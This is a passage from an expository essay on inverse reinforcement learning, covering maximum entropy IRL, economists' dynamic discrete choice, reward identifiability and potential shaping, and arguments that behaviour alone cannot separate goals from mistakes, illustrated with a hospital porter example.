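Many different patterns of behaviour can match the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the pattern that is as random as it can be while still matching. Any other would build in a preference that the demonstrations don't support. When actions have predictable results, this leads to a simple formula for the probability of a whole path:

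P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward.

To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The direction of each step, the gradient of the log-probability of the demonstrations, is

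observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the demonstrator passes the ward less often than the current weights predict, the program raises the penalty for passing it until the predicted and observed counts agree. Suppose the program starts with goal B for the porter who takes the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20. Goal B predicts 0.12 passes per trip, but the recordings show 0.05, so the program raises the penalty. With the penalty for each minute fixed at 1, the penalty for passing the ward settles at about 4.9.

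Ng and Russell's condition could establish only that the porter's penalty for the ward is at least 2. The more precise estimate of 4.9 comes from her lapse. If exceptions become rarer as a preference gets stronger, their rate measures the strength of the preference. But this works only if her exceptions follow the formula. If she was half asleep that night, the 4.9 reflects her tiredness as well as her concern for the patients.

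On a large map, the program can't list every path, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate how often the model's paths pass through each place. They need an approximation when actions have uncertain results, and it assumes that this uncertainty has little effect on what people choose.

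Working with whole paths also avoids a distortion in the Boltzmann model. Suppose there are three equally good routes. One leaves at the first junction, and the other two share a road before dividing. Someone who makes a Boltzmann choice at each junction, judging each road by the best route beyond it, takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. If drivers use the three routes equally, a learner with the junction-by-junction model will wrongly infer that they dislike the first one, because it expects that route to be used half the time. The two models agree for the porter, who has one junction and two routes.

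Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The map had more than 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described properties such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips that were not in the training data, the method's most likely route covered 79% of the distance the driver travelled. The fastest route covered 72%, which shows that the drivers were trading time against other things. The best version of the junction-by-junction model covered 78%, so the gain over it was small.

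The program uses the same weights to predict where a driver is going. For each possible destination, it compares the route so far with the routes a driver heading there would probably take. In one example, a taxi drives west, which would be a very inefficient way to reach any of three destinations in the east. The route fits both of the remaining destinations, which are in the west, so the program divides the probability between them mainly according to how often taxis go to each.

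### The economists' version

Economists had built this model earlier, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In their version, the porter always picks the best action, and her exceptions come from things the observer can't see, such as the nurse's message. The observer treats this hidden part of her reward as a random number, usually drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. In the maximum entropy version, she has no hidden information and gets a small bonus for being unpredictable.

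Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with matching scales, both stories lead to the same equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

The two explanations also lead to the same choice rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Q comes from Bellman's equation with a softened maximum, so a state with several good options is worth slightly more than a state with one. Because both explanations assign the same probability to every possible recording, no number of recordings can show whether the porter took the shorter corridor that one night because of a nurse's message or on a whim. A robot that has to decide what to do when a nurse speaks to it would need to know which explanation is right.

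The economists also brought their own methods. Rust's method guesses a reward function, solves the equation, calculates how probable the recorded choices are, and adjusts the guess. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a shortcut that calculates differences in value directly from how often people choose each option. The porter's odds of 19 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 2.9, so the long route must be better for her by the equivalent of 2.9 minutes of walking. Adding the route's two extra minutes gives a penalty of 4.9 for the ward, the same figure as before.

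Researchers who study travel have used both traditions and are cautious about interpreting the results. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward function can reproduce people's current routes and still fail to predict how they will respond to a toll or a closed road. One reason is that a flexible reward function can count the effects of other things, such as unavailable routes, as preferences. If cleaners lock the shorter corridor on 19 nights out of 20, a learner without data on the lock will infer a strong dislike of the ward. The paper's review of work up to August 2026 found only limited evidence from real interventions or from road networks other than the one a model was trained on.

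### Imitation with a critic

Some methods that grew out of IRL never produce a usable goal. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, one neural network controls the robot and a second, the critic, is trained to classify pairs of states and actions as the porter's or the robot's. The robot receives reward when the critic classifies its behaviour as the porter's. Because the robot practises in the environment or a simulator, its training includes the consequences of its own errors, which a behavioural clone's training does not.

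The method matches what Kang calls *occupancy*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Once the match is perfect, the critic cannot distinguish the robot's behaviour from the porter's, so it gives every state-action pair the same score. The robot now behaves like the porter, but the critic's scores no longer favour the longer corridor over the shorter one, and they would not help if the ward moved.

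The scores varied earlier in training, but they measured how the robot's behaviour differed from the porter's. If the porter took the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20 and the robot took it every night, the critic would have rewarded the robot for going past the ward. Adversarial IRL, a 2017 variant, structures the critic so that training leaves a useful reward function, but it is guaranteed to recover the true reward only under restrictive conditions.

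### Telling an aim from a side effect

A person at work changes many things without meaning to. A porter delivering a trolley also switches on the corridor lights and wears down the trolley's wheels. A learner that counted every effect as part of the goal would switch on the lights even in daytime.

Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, address a case where the goal is hard to infer. In a video, a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or she may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way. The actions and the final arrangement of the kitchen are the same in both cases.

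Their program looks at how far the box moved. For each possible aim g, it compares the movement in the video with the most efficient way of achieving that aim:

P(movement | g) ∝ exp(−[cost of the movement + cost of what remains to be done]) / exp(−[least cost of achieving g])

The program scores a possible aim highly if the person wasted little effort in pursuing it. Suppose someone moves a box 30 centimetres, which puts it in storage and out of a bowl's path. If the box had to travel 28 centimetres to clear the path but only 15 to reach storage, clearing the path is the better explanation. If 5 centimetres would have cleared the path and storage was 28 away, the person probably wanted the box in storage. The program estimates the least effort each result required by tracking the objects in three dimensions and searching for the shortest path to that result. It then removes any intended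 effects that only prepared for later ones, such as putting a bowl on the stove to cook its contents.

Huang and colleagues filmed 96 demonstrations of 24 cooking tasks in a mock kitchen. In each task, a box or bottle blocked one of the steps, and moving it to a particular place might or might not be part of the goal. Their program identified the whole goal exactly in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for the best rival method, which had learned from statistics of earlier demonstrations, and 29% for a version of the program that didn't consider whether an object was in the way. Treating everything true at the end as the goal never worked, because it included too many accidental results. In one trial, a robot watched a person move a sugar box and cook some tinned meat, then did the cooking in a real kitchen. It didn't move the sugar box there, because the box wasn't in the way.

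Even so, the program got some part of the goal wrong more than half the time, even though the conditions were favourable. It chose from a known list of possible effects, and Huang and colleagues assumed that the demonstrators were trying to make their aims clear, which a porter on her normal round doesn't try to do.

### Learning from finished work

If only the outcome matters, a learner might be able to infer the goal from examples of that outcome, without a demonstration. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) give a robot five pictures of a finished task, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate. The robot uses them to learn a *goal classifier*, a network that estimates the probability that a new picture also shows success. It then uses this estimate as its reward and works out for itself how to increase it. The classifier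 doesn't require a model of the dynamics or a record of anyone's actions, but the robot still has to know or discover what its own actions do.

Five pictures are consistent with a huge number of goals, because they may all share incidental details, such as a blue plate or the robot's arm being on the left. Xie and colleagues first train the network on examples of success and failure from many other tasks, so that it learns what usually matters. For arranging objects, they used 122 tasks and 5,490 pictures with the arm in random positions, which taught the network to ignore the arm and attend to where the objects lay relative to each other. This earlier training serves the same purpose as prior probabilities in the Bayesian method.

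In a simulated building, an agent trained with these classifiers reached the right object in 78% of 45 trials. Agents rewarded for making their view resemble the example pictures did so in 33% or 44%, depending on how the program measured resemblance. In another test, a simulated gripper had to arrange a string of pearls into a given shape. The agent trained with a classifier came about twice as close to the shape as the agents that matched pictures, but most of its failures were arrangements that the classifier mislabelled as finished. Xie and colleagues had already tried to limit such errors by setting the reward to zero unless the classifier was confident.

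Pictures of results also leave out anything the person cared about along the way. A trolley parked outside the operating theatre looks the same whichever corridor the porter used. A robot trained on such pictures could learn to deliver the trolley, but if it had any reason to be quick, it would take the shorter corridor past the ward.

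## What does even faultless behaviour leave undecided?

A woman comes into a hallway with two doors and always takes the left one, which leads to room X. The right door leads to room Y. One learner concludes that she likes going left, and another that she likes room X. Both predict her perfectly, and more watching would not favour either of them. Then a builder swaps the rooms, so that the left door leads to Y. The first learner still goes left, copying what she did, while the second goes right to reach room X, which it takes to be her goal. The second learner may be wrong, because she may have been going left to avoid a stiff handle on the right door.

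This uncertainty would remain even with faultless behaviour and unlimited data. Mistakes, false beliefs and wrong behavioural models make the problem worse, but suppose for now that there are none, and that the learner knows the dynamics and has watched long enough to know the demonstrator's whole policy. A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data of this kind would determine it, and *partially identifiable* if the data would narrow down the candidates but leave more than one.

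### Reward functions that lead to the same choices

A constant reward function makes any behaviour optimal, as with the porter who cared about nothing, and Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can rule out such a function. A learner guaranteed to recognise people without goals would misjudge some people who have them, because somebody who doesn't care which door she takes may happen to take the left one every time, just as somebody who prefers it would. Amin and Singh therefore let the learner assume that the demonstrator wants something. The Boltzmann model avoids this problem because a Boltzmann-rational person with no preferences would take each door half the time.

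Adding the same amount to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, also generally leaves the best choices unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant does not affect the best choices if the task goes on indefinitely, but if the porter's trip ends on delivery, an extra point for every minute would give her a reason to delay. Under the Boltzmann model, a learner that knows α can also recover the scale of the rewards from how often people choose the worse option.

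*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is harder to spot. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. With β as the discount factor, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any number for each state. The demonstrator gains βΦ(s′) on arriving in a state and loses Φ(s) at the next step. Suppose β is 0.9, the hospital laundry has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Entering the laundry then adds 9 points, staying there for a step subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. With discounting, a visit that includes one step of staying adds 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The porter therefore has no more reason to visit the laundry than before,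 although the new reward function seems to describe somebody who likes entering it and dislikes leaving.

On every path, the amount added at each step cancels the amount subtracted at the next, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every path from the same start by the same amount, and the best path is still the best. Kang gives a similar proof for demonstrators who choose partly at random. Shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, which cancels out of the formula for each action's probability.

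Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that gives the full extent of this freedom under the maximum entropy model. Choose any values V for the states, however strange. There is exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the demonstrator's policy:

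r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In a hospital with 1,000 states, the learner can therefore choose 1,000 numbers freely and still explain everything the porter does.

The simplest choice is to set every value to zero, which leaves r(s, a) = log π(a | s). If the porter takes the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20, this reward function gives about −0.05 for the longer corridor and −3.0 for the shorter one. It describes a person who wants only to act as she already does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this fact to argue that behavioural cloning, which only copies how a person acts, already solves the IRL problem if any reward function that fits will do.

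Economists knew much of this before machine learning researchers did. Kang cites Rust's 1994 work and credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice when the dynamics and discount factor are known. Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for IRL in 2021.

### When an ambiguity starts to matter

Nobody needs a unique reward function if all the candidates lead to the same decisions. Skalse and Abate therefore compare what the demonstrator's behaviour leaves open with what a particular use of the reward function requires. For demonstrators who follow the Boltzmann or maximum entropy model, they prove that two ambiguities remain, potential shaping and one they call *S′-redistribution*. The second changes the rewards for particular outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same:

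Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

If the hospital lift is quick on half the nights and slow on the other half, a reward of 2 for a quick ride and −2 for a slow one has the same average as a reward of 0 for both, so the porter would use the lift equally often under either. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward without affecting behaviour, which explains the example of the two doors. Before the builder came, going left never led to room Y. The learner that assigns reward to going left gives "left, then Y" a reward of 1, the learner that assigns reward to reaching X gives it 0, and no observation of the old building can show which is right.

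Neither ambiguity does any harm as long as the environment stays the same. Every reward function that fits a Boltzmann or maximum entropy demonstrator ranks all possible policies in the same order as her true one. A demonstrator who always chooses optimally reveals less than one who makes mistakes in a known pattern, because mistakes show how much worse the demonstrator thinks the alternatives are. The reward functions that fit an optimal demonstrator agree on which policies are best, provided that she sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, but they can disagree about the order of all the others.

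The guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate prove that, however the demonstrator behaves, some of the reward functions that fit her behaviour in one environment have different best policies in another. This is true even if the environments differ only slightly and in a single state. Their measure of the difference between reward functions runs from 0 to 1, and two that fit her behaviour can differ by the full 1.

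A tiny change can do this much because the rewards can be very large. Rewards of 1,000,000 for a quick lift and −1,000,000 for a slow one also average zero when each happens half the time. If an engineer oils the lift and it is now quick 51% of the time, the average becomes 20,000, and a robot with this reward function would keep riding up and down. The proof covers every reward function that fits the behaviour, including absurd ones like this, which a learner with any preference for small or simple rewards would avoid. So the result rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't imply that learned rewards usually fail in new places.

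Changing the discount factor makes potential shaping harmful too. Suppose a robot learns the reward function with the bonus for entering the laundry, but its designers give it a discount factor of 0.5 instead of the porter's 0.9. The visit is now worth 9 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 10, or 6 points, because the robot discounts the later penalties more heavily than the porter does. The robot may well go to the laundry before making its delivery.

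Shaping alone does not change which behaviour is best, even under new dynamics, because its terms cancel along any path through the new building. But many methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, so they have to average the potential of the next state over the old dynamics. When the building changes, that average is wrong and the terms no longer cancel.

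### Choosing one answer by assumption

Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, which Kang calls the *anchor action*. In Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model and doesn't have to be inferred. Hotz and Miller's shortcut gives the difference in value between each action and the anchor. Since the anchor's reward is known, the only unknowns left in Bellman's equation are the values of the states, and the equation has one solution. The rewards of all the other actions can be calculated from those values.

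*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this method to cases with no obvious anchor. Engineers can instead fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by requiring the rewards of all actions to average zero. In medicine, they could base this assumption on records of how patients fared under standard care.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair while the environment and discount factor stay the same, since every candidate then gives the same comparison between policies. But the 2025 paper notes that predictions for new dynamics or a new discount factor depend on the normalisation. Suppose the porter finds waiting restful in the stores but nerve-racking beside the ward. Engineers who give waiting a reward of zero in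 both places will predict her behaviour correctly in the old building, but their error remains in the rewards of all her other actions and may send the robot the wrong way when the ward moves.

Another way to choose is to prefer simple goals. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study people whose goals can change during a task. This makes the ambiguity worse, because a different reward function at every step could explain any behaviour. One of their algorithms provably finds the explanation with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end of the task, keeping each reward function for as long as that function can explain the behaviour before introducing another. A second method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible.

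These assumptions are often sensible. If the porter takes the longer corridor all night, one steady concern for the patients is a better explanation than a new whim at every junction. But two explanations can be equally simple. Shehab and colleagues mention an agent that moves from A to B, which could be because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Simplicity also can't separate the goals "left is good" and "room X is good", because each rewards only one thing.

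### Learning from rearranged environments

Swapping the rooms also helps show what the woman wanted. If she now goes right, she probably wanted room X, and if she still goes left, she probably cared about the door. Amin and Singh develop this idea by dividing the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers reward functions that would produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, which in their account differ only in units and zero point. *Experimental unidentifiability* covers reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the environments the learner has seen, but not in every possible environment.

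They illustrate the second kind with a grid of squares in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square called y may also carry a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever a shortest path passes through it. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If its discount factor is 0.9, the seven extra steps reduce a reward's value to about 48%, so y's reward must be at least that fraction of x's, ignoring anything the agent collects on the way.

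Amin and Singh prove that if a learner can design environments freely, a number proportional to log(d/ε) is enough to learn the rewards of d states to a precision of ε. The learner first looks for the best state by asking the demonstrator to choose between staying in one state of a pair and moving to the other. A single environment can include all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. The learner finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds, it halves its uncertainty about each state's reward in every round. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles.

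Amin and Singh admit that nobody could control a person's surroundings like this, so they also tested a learner that could only put up walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it could. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Learning from a single maze left an error above 5, even when that maze was the best of 100.

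These results depend on Amin and Singh's assumption that rewards attach only to states. In the two-door example, unless the description of a state includes the door she came through, the candidate rewards don't include "left is good", so their learner would have ruled out the stiff handle before the first experiment.

### Learning from several people

Instead of moving one person between buildings, a learner could watch two people who have the same goals and work in different buildings. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the same reward function in two ways, which must agree for every state and action:

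log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

The learner knows everything here except the values V₁ and V₂, so with |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's choices. The reward can therefore be identified up to that constant exactly when the equations contain 2|S| − 1 independent conditions. Rolland and colleagues test this by calculating the rank of the matrix formed from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors. Watching two people in the same building can also be enough if one is more patient than the other.

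The buildings don't have to differ in any special way. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random examples, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed the test. In a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two demonstrators, one whose moves went in a random direction 20% of the time and one whose moves did so 40% of the time.

However, the test always fails if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including what the demonstrators do. Suppose a timer controls the temperature of the hospital corridors. A porter's choices can't show whether she likes the warmth, because they don't affect it, and watching more porters doesn't help. This doesn't matter for a robot that only pushes trolleys, but it would matter if the hospital put the robot in charge of the heating.

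Suitable differences are hard to find with real people. A company can ask a driver to try several kinds of terrain, but a hospital won't rebuild its corridors 27 times to find out what a porter wants. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as her surroundings change naturally, which happens all the time in economics and finance. Some surroundings hardly change, though, as with the Danish car tax. Even when they do change, the method needs her to notice and adapt while her goals stay the same. If a new ward sister arrives in the week the ward moves, the learner can't tell whether the sister or the move altered the porter's route. Watching several people has a similar weakness. The equations allow people to differ only in their buildings and their patience, so a porter who cares less about noise than the others would corrupt the result.

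### Predicting behaviour without identifying the goal

A learner that has to act in one new environment may not need the full reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that two demonstrators are enough for a third environment exactly when watching another demonstrator there would teach the learner nothing more about the reward. They tested this in a grid where the wind could blow in four directions and push the agent off course. The agent can't affect the wind, so the reward was never fully identifiable. But after the learner had watched four experts in different wind conditions, its recovered reward function led to the right behaviour in winds it hadn't seen.

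In one model, a learner learned from two versions of a firm that decided how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. The two versions gave the learner 552 independent conditions, but it needed 799 to identify the firm's reward. It could still predict the firm's decisions in a third version, where the random variation was 15 times as large as in the more variable of the first two. When the researchers told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, including sales and investment, it could identify the weights exactly.

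In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a different unknown, an AI agent's internal model of the world. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances in which it makes them and the resulting rewards. They assume that the agent knows the true effects of its decisions in the original environment and chooses what it believes to be best. They then work out which decisions the observer can rule out if the environment changes.

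In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Of the original patients, 40% already had that blood pressure. The first treatment worked for all of them and the second for half, which gives the first a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure. If only the first treatment would work for them, its lead grows to 80 points, and if only the second would, the first falls 40 points behind. The AI could believe either extreme or anything in between, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

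If 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the first treatment's lead would be between 35 and 55 points, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose the second. An agent is therefore more predictable when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the agent has learned of some change, and not what it is, can't rule out any decision. Some of the agent's beliefs stay hidden even if nothing changes. For example, one definition of a fair decision is that the patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and an observer can't tell from behaviour whether the AI believes this is true.

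These bounds also assume that the observer can see the agent's reward, which a learner in IRL can't see. Bellot and colleagues find that without a known connection between what the observer measures and what the agent wants, the observer can conclude nothing about the agent's choices in a new environment. A partial connection gives weaker bounds. Suppose that when the hospital's test shows a patient to be healthy, the AI's own measure of success agrees at least 90% of the time. The first treatment could then be up to 64 points worse by the AI's measure, instead of 40. An engineer who uses noise readings from the ward to predict where the porter will go next relies on the same kind of connection, between what the meter records and what she cares about.

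## Can goals be told apart from mistakes and false beliefs?

A porter who makes the same detour every night may not care about the ward at all. Under a new hypothesis, C, she cares only about speed but wrongly believes that the shorter corridor is shut, perhaps because nobody told her it had reopened. She would then take the longer corridor with probability 1. Under goal B, which includes a penalty of 4 for passing the ward, that probability is 0.88. Three detours therefore have probability 1 under C and 0.88³, or 0.68, under B. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the two would now assign about 59% to C and 41% to B.

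Each further detour makes B less likely, multiplying the odds in favour of C by about 1.14, and after ten the probability of C is 78%. The learner could replace B with the hypothesis that the porter minds the noise so much that she almost never takes the shorter corridor, but this can at best fit the detours as well as C does. So no number of trips of this kind can establish that she wants the ward quiet. A robot that settles on C and knows that the shorter corridor is open will take its trolleys past the sleeping patients.

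If she took the shorter corridor once and then went back to the longer one, that would be strong evidence against C, because she would know by then that the shorter one was open. The learner could still suppose that she thinks it is shut on most nights.

### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in its most general form. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that comes between the porter's goals and her actions, including her skill, habits, biases and false beliefs. Her behaviour is the result of applying one to the other:

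p(R) = π

The Boltzmann model is one assumption about p. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner could conclude with no assumption about p, if it knew the environment and the person's whole policy.

Their first theorem is that for every reward function and every policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. The porter might want to wake the patients or to visit the laundry as often as possible, and some planner would produce her detour from either goal.

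Rearranging the building does not help here. It helped with the two doors only because the learner could assume that the woman chose well. Without that assumption, each new building only adds more choices for the planner to reproduce, and some planner can always reproduce them all.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how badly a robot could do if it acted in this state of ignorance. They measure the damage by *regret*, the reward a robot loses by following its own policy π instead of the best one:

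Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V*(R) is the value of the best policy for R, and V(π, R) is the value of π for R. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and reward function.

With two corridors, each worth something between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when a robot takes a corridor worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A robot that always takes the same corridor risks this loss. If it tosses a coin instead, it loses 1 on average whichever corridor is better, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Watching the porter has not improved the guarantee. But like Skalse and Abate's result about new environments, this one doesn't predict how a typical robot will fare.

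### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Such results are common in the theory of learning, and researchers usually get around them by preferring simpler explanations. Many patterns fit any set of data, but most are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They construct three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour that are about as simple as any explanation can be, and a fourth that reverses the true one.

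| Explanation | How the porter chooses | What she wants | What a competent robot with that goal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows her usual policy whatever the rewards are | Nothing | Anything, because all actions are equally good |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | Copies her |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does | Avoids whatever she would do |
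| Goal B reversed | Takes the worse of the two routes | Long walks and noise beside the ward | Takes the shorter corridor past the ward |

In the last row, the longer corridor is worth 5 and the shorter one 7, so a porter who always picks the worse route makes the detour. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, two reversals cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The argument that the first three are simple has two steps. First, one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", converts any explanation that fits into the policy, so no such explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Second, a few lines of code can build each of the three from the policy, so none of them is much more complex than the policy. The greedy porter's reward function, for instance, gives 1 to the action her policy would choose and 0 to any other. The reversed explanation is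 about as simple as the original because a program that looks for the lowest score is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that the four explanations fit, but their proofs about simplicity depend on the programming language, because a program's length does. They call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any explanation into one of the four never adds more than c to its length, and the simplicity proofs hold for such languages. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the porter's true goal and planner, and the true explanation would then be the simplest.

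Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining claim, that the true explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. By "true" they mean an explanation that matches human judgements about what is rational, and they argue that these judgements contain much information that behaviour does not. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is weaker evidence.

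The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation is about as complex as the absurd ones, and simplicity still can't be relied on to pick it out. Even a small difference in complexity can matter, because if a learner halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. But those ten bits could as easily favour the wrong explanation.

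Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure includes the program's running time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes the first three explanations. But a learner could still mix those explanations, treating the porter as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

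### Unlimited data and computing power

Christiano reached a similar conclusion in a different way, in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but Christiano thinks even this version of the problem is far from solved.

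His reason is that the usual way to improve a model is to make it predict better, but a robot that acts on even a perfect predictive model of the porter will only copy her, including her lapses and false beliefs. To do better than her, the robot needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can tell which of her behaviour to disregard. We can't check that model by how well it predicts, because B and C, each with a suitable planner, can predict every trip equally well.

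Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". Most models in use are very simple, such as random noise added to good choices. He thinks people are a complicated mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, and that describing how they fall short of their goals may be as hard as describing their behaviour completely. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which would be no use to a machine meant to help the porter. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

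This argument relies on the lack of any known method, so it proves less than the theorems do. But it better explains why the problem should worry engineers. They can expect ordinary progress in AI to improve predictions, but not to provide a standard for deciding which behaviour was a mistake.

### Interpreting beliefs and desires together

Philosophers had already encountered this problem when they asked what makes it true that a person believes or wants something. The porter's actions depend on her beliefs and desires together. An observer who knew either could work out the other, but the observer starts out knowing neither.

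In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to measure both beliefs and desires from choices between bets. He first looked for an event that the person thinks is as likely as not. Suppose the porter would rather have a day off than a box of chocolates. If she doesn't care whether she gets the day off on heads and the chocolates on tails, or the other way round, she must think that heads and tails are equally likely. Her choices between bets on the coin can then be used to measure how much more she values one thing than another, and those values can be used to measure how probable she thinks other events are. The method works only if her choices are coherent and she doesn't care about the coin for its own sake. Donald Davidson pointed out that she must also understand the bets as the observer does. He wanted to work out the meanings of her words at the same time as her beliefs and desires, and thought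 this possible only if the observer assumes that she is largely consistent and mostly right about the world.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, including the state of his brain, and asks what would determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. He answers with a set of constraints taken from common sense. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, he must believe and want what he ought to by the observer's standards, given his evidence and training.

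An observer applying charity should prefer B if the porter walked past the open doors of the shorter corridor yesterday, because she should then believe it is open. If she last saw a "closed" sign there, the observer in her place would also have falsely believed it was closed. Her route is the same in both cases, so the observer has to know what she has seen as well as what she does.

Lewis accepts that some questions about a person may have no answer, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't refute this, because the absurd explanations they use violate Charity. But Lewis admits that his reply is a statement of faith, and it doesn't help the designer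 of a learner find the missing constraint.

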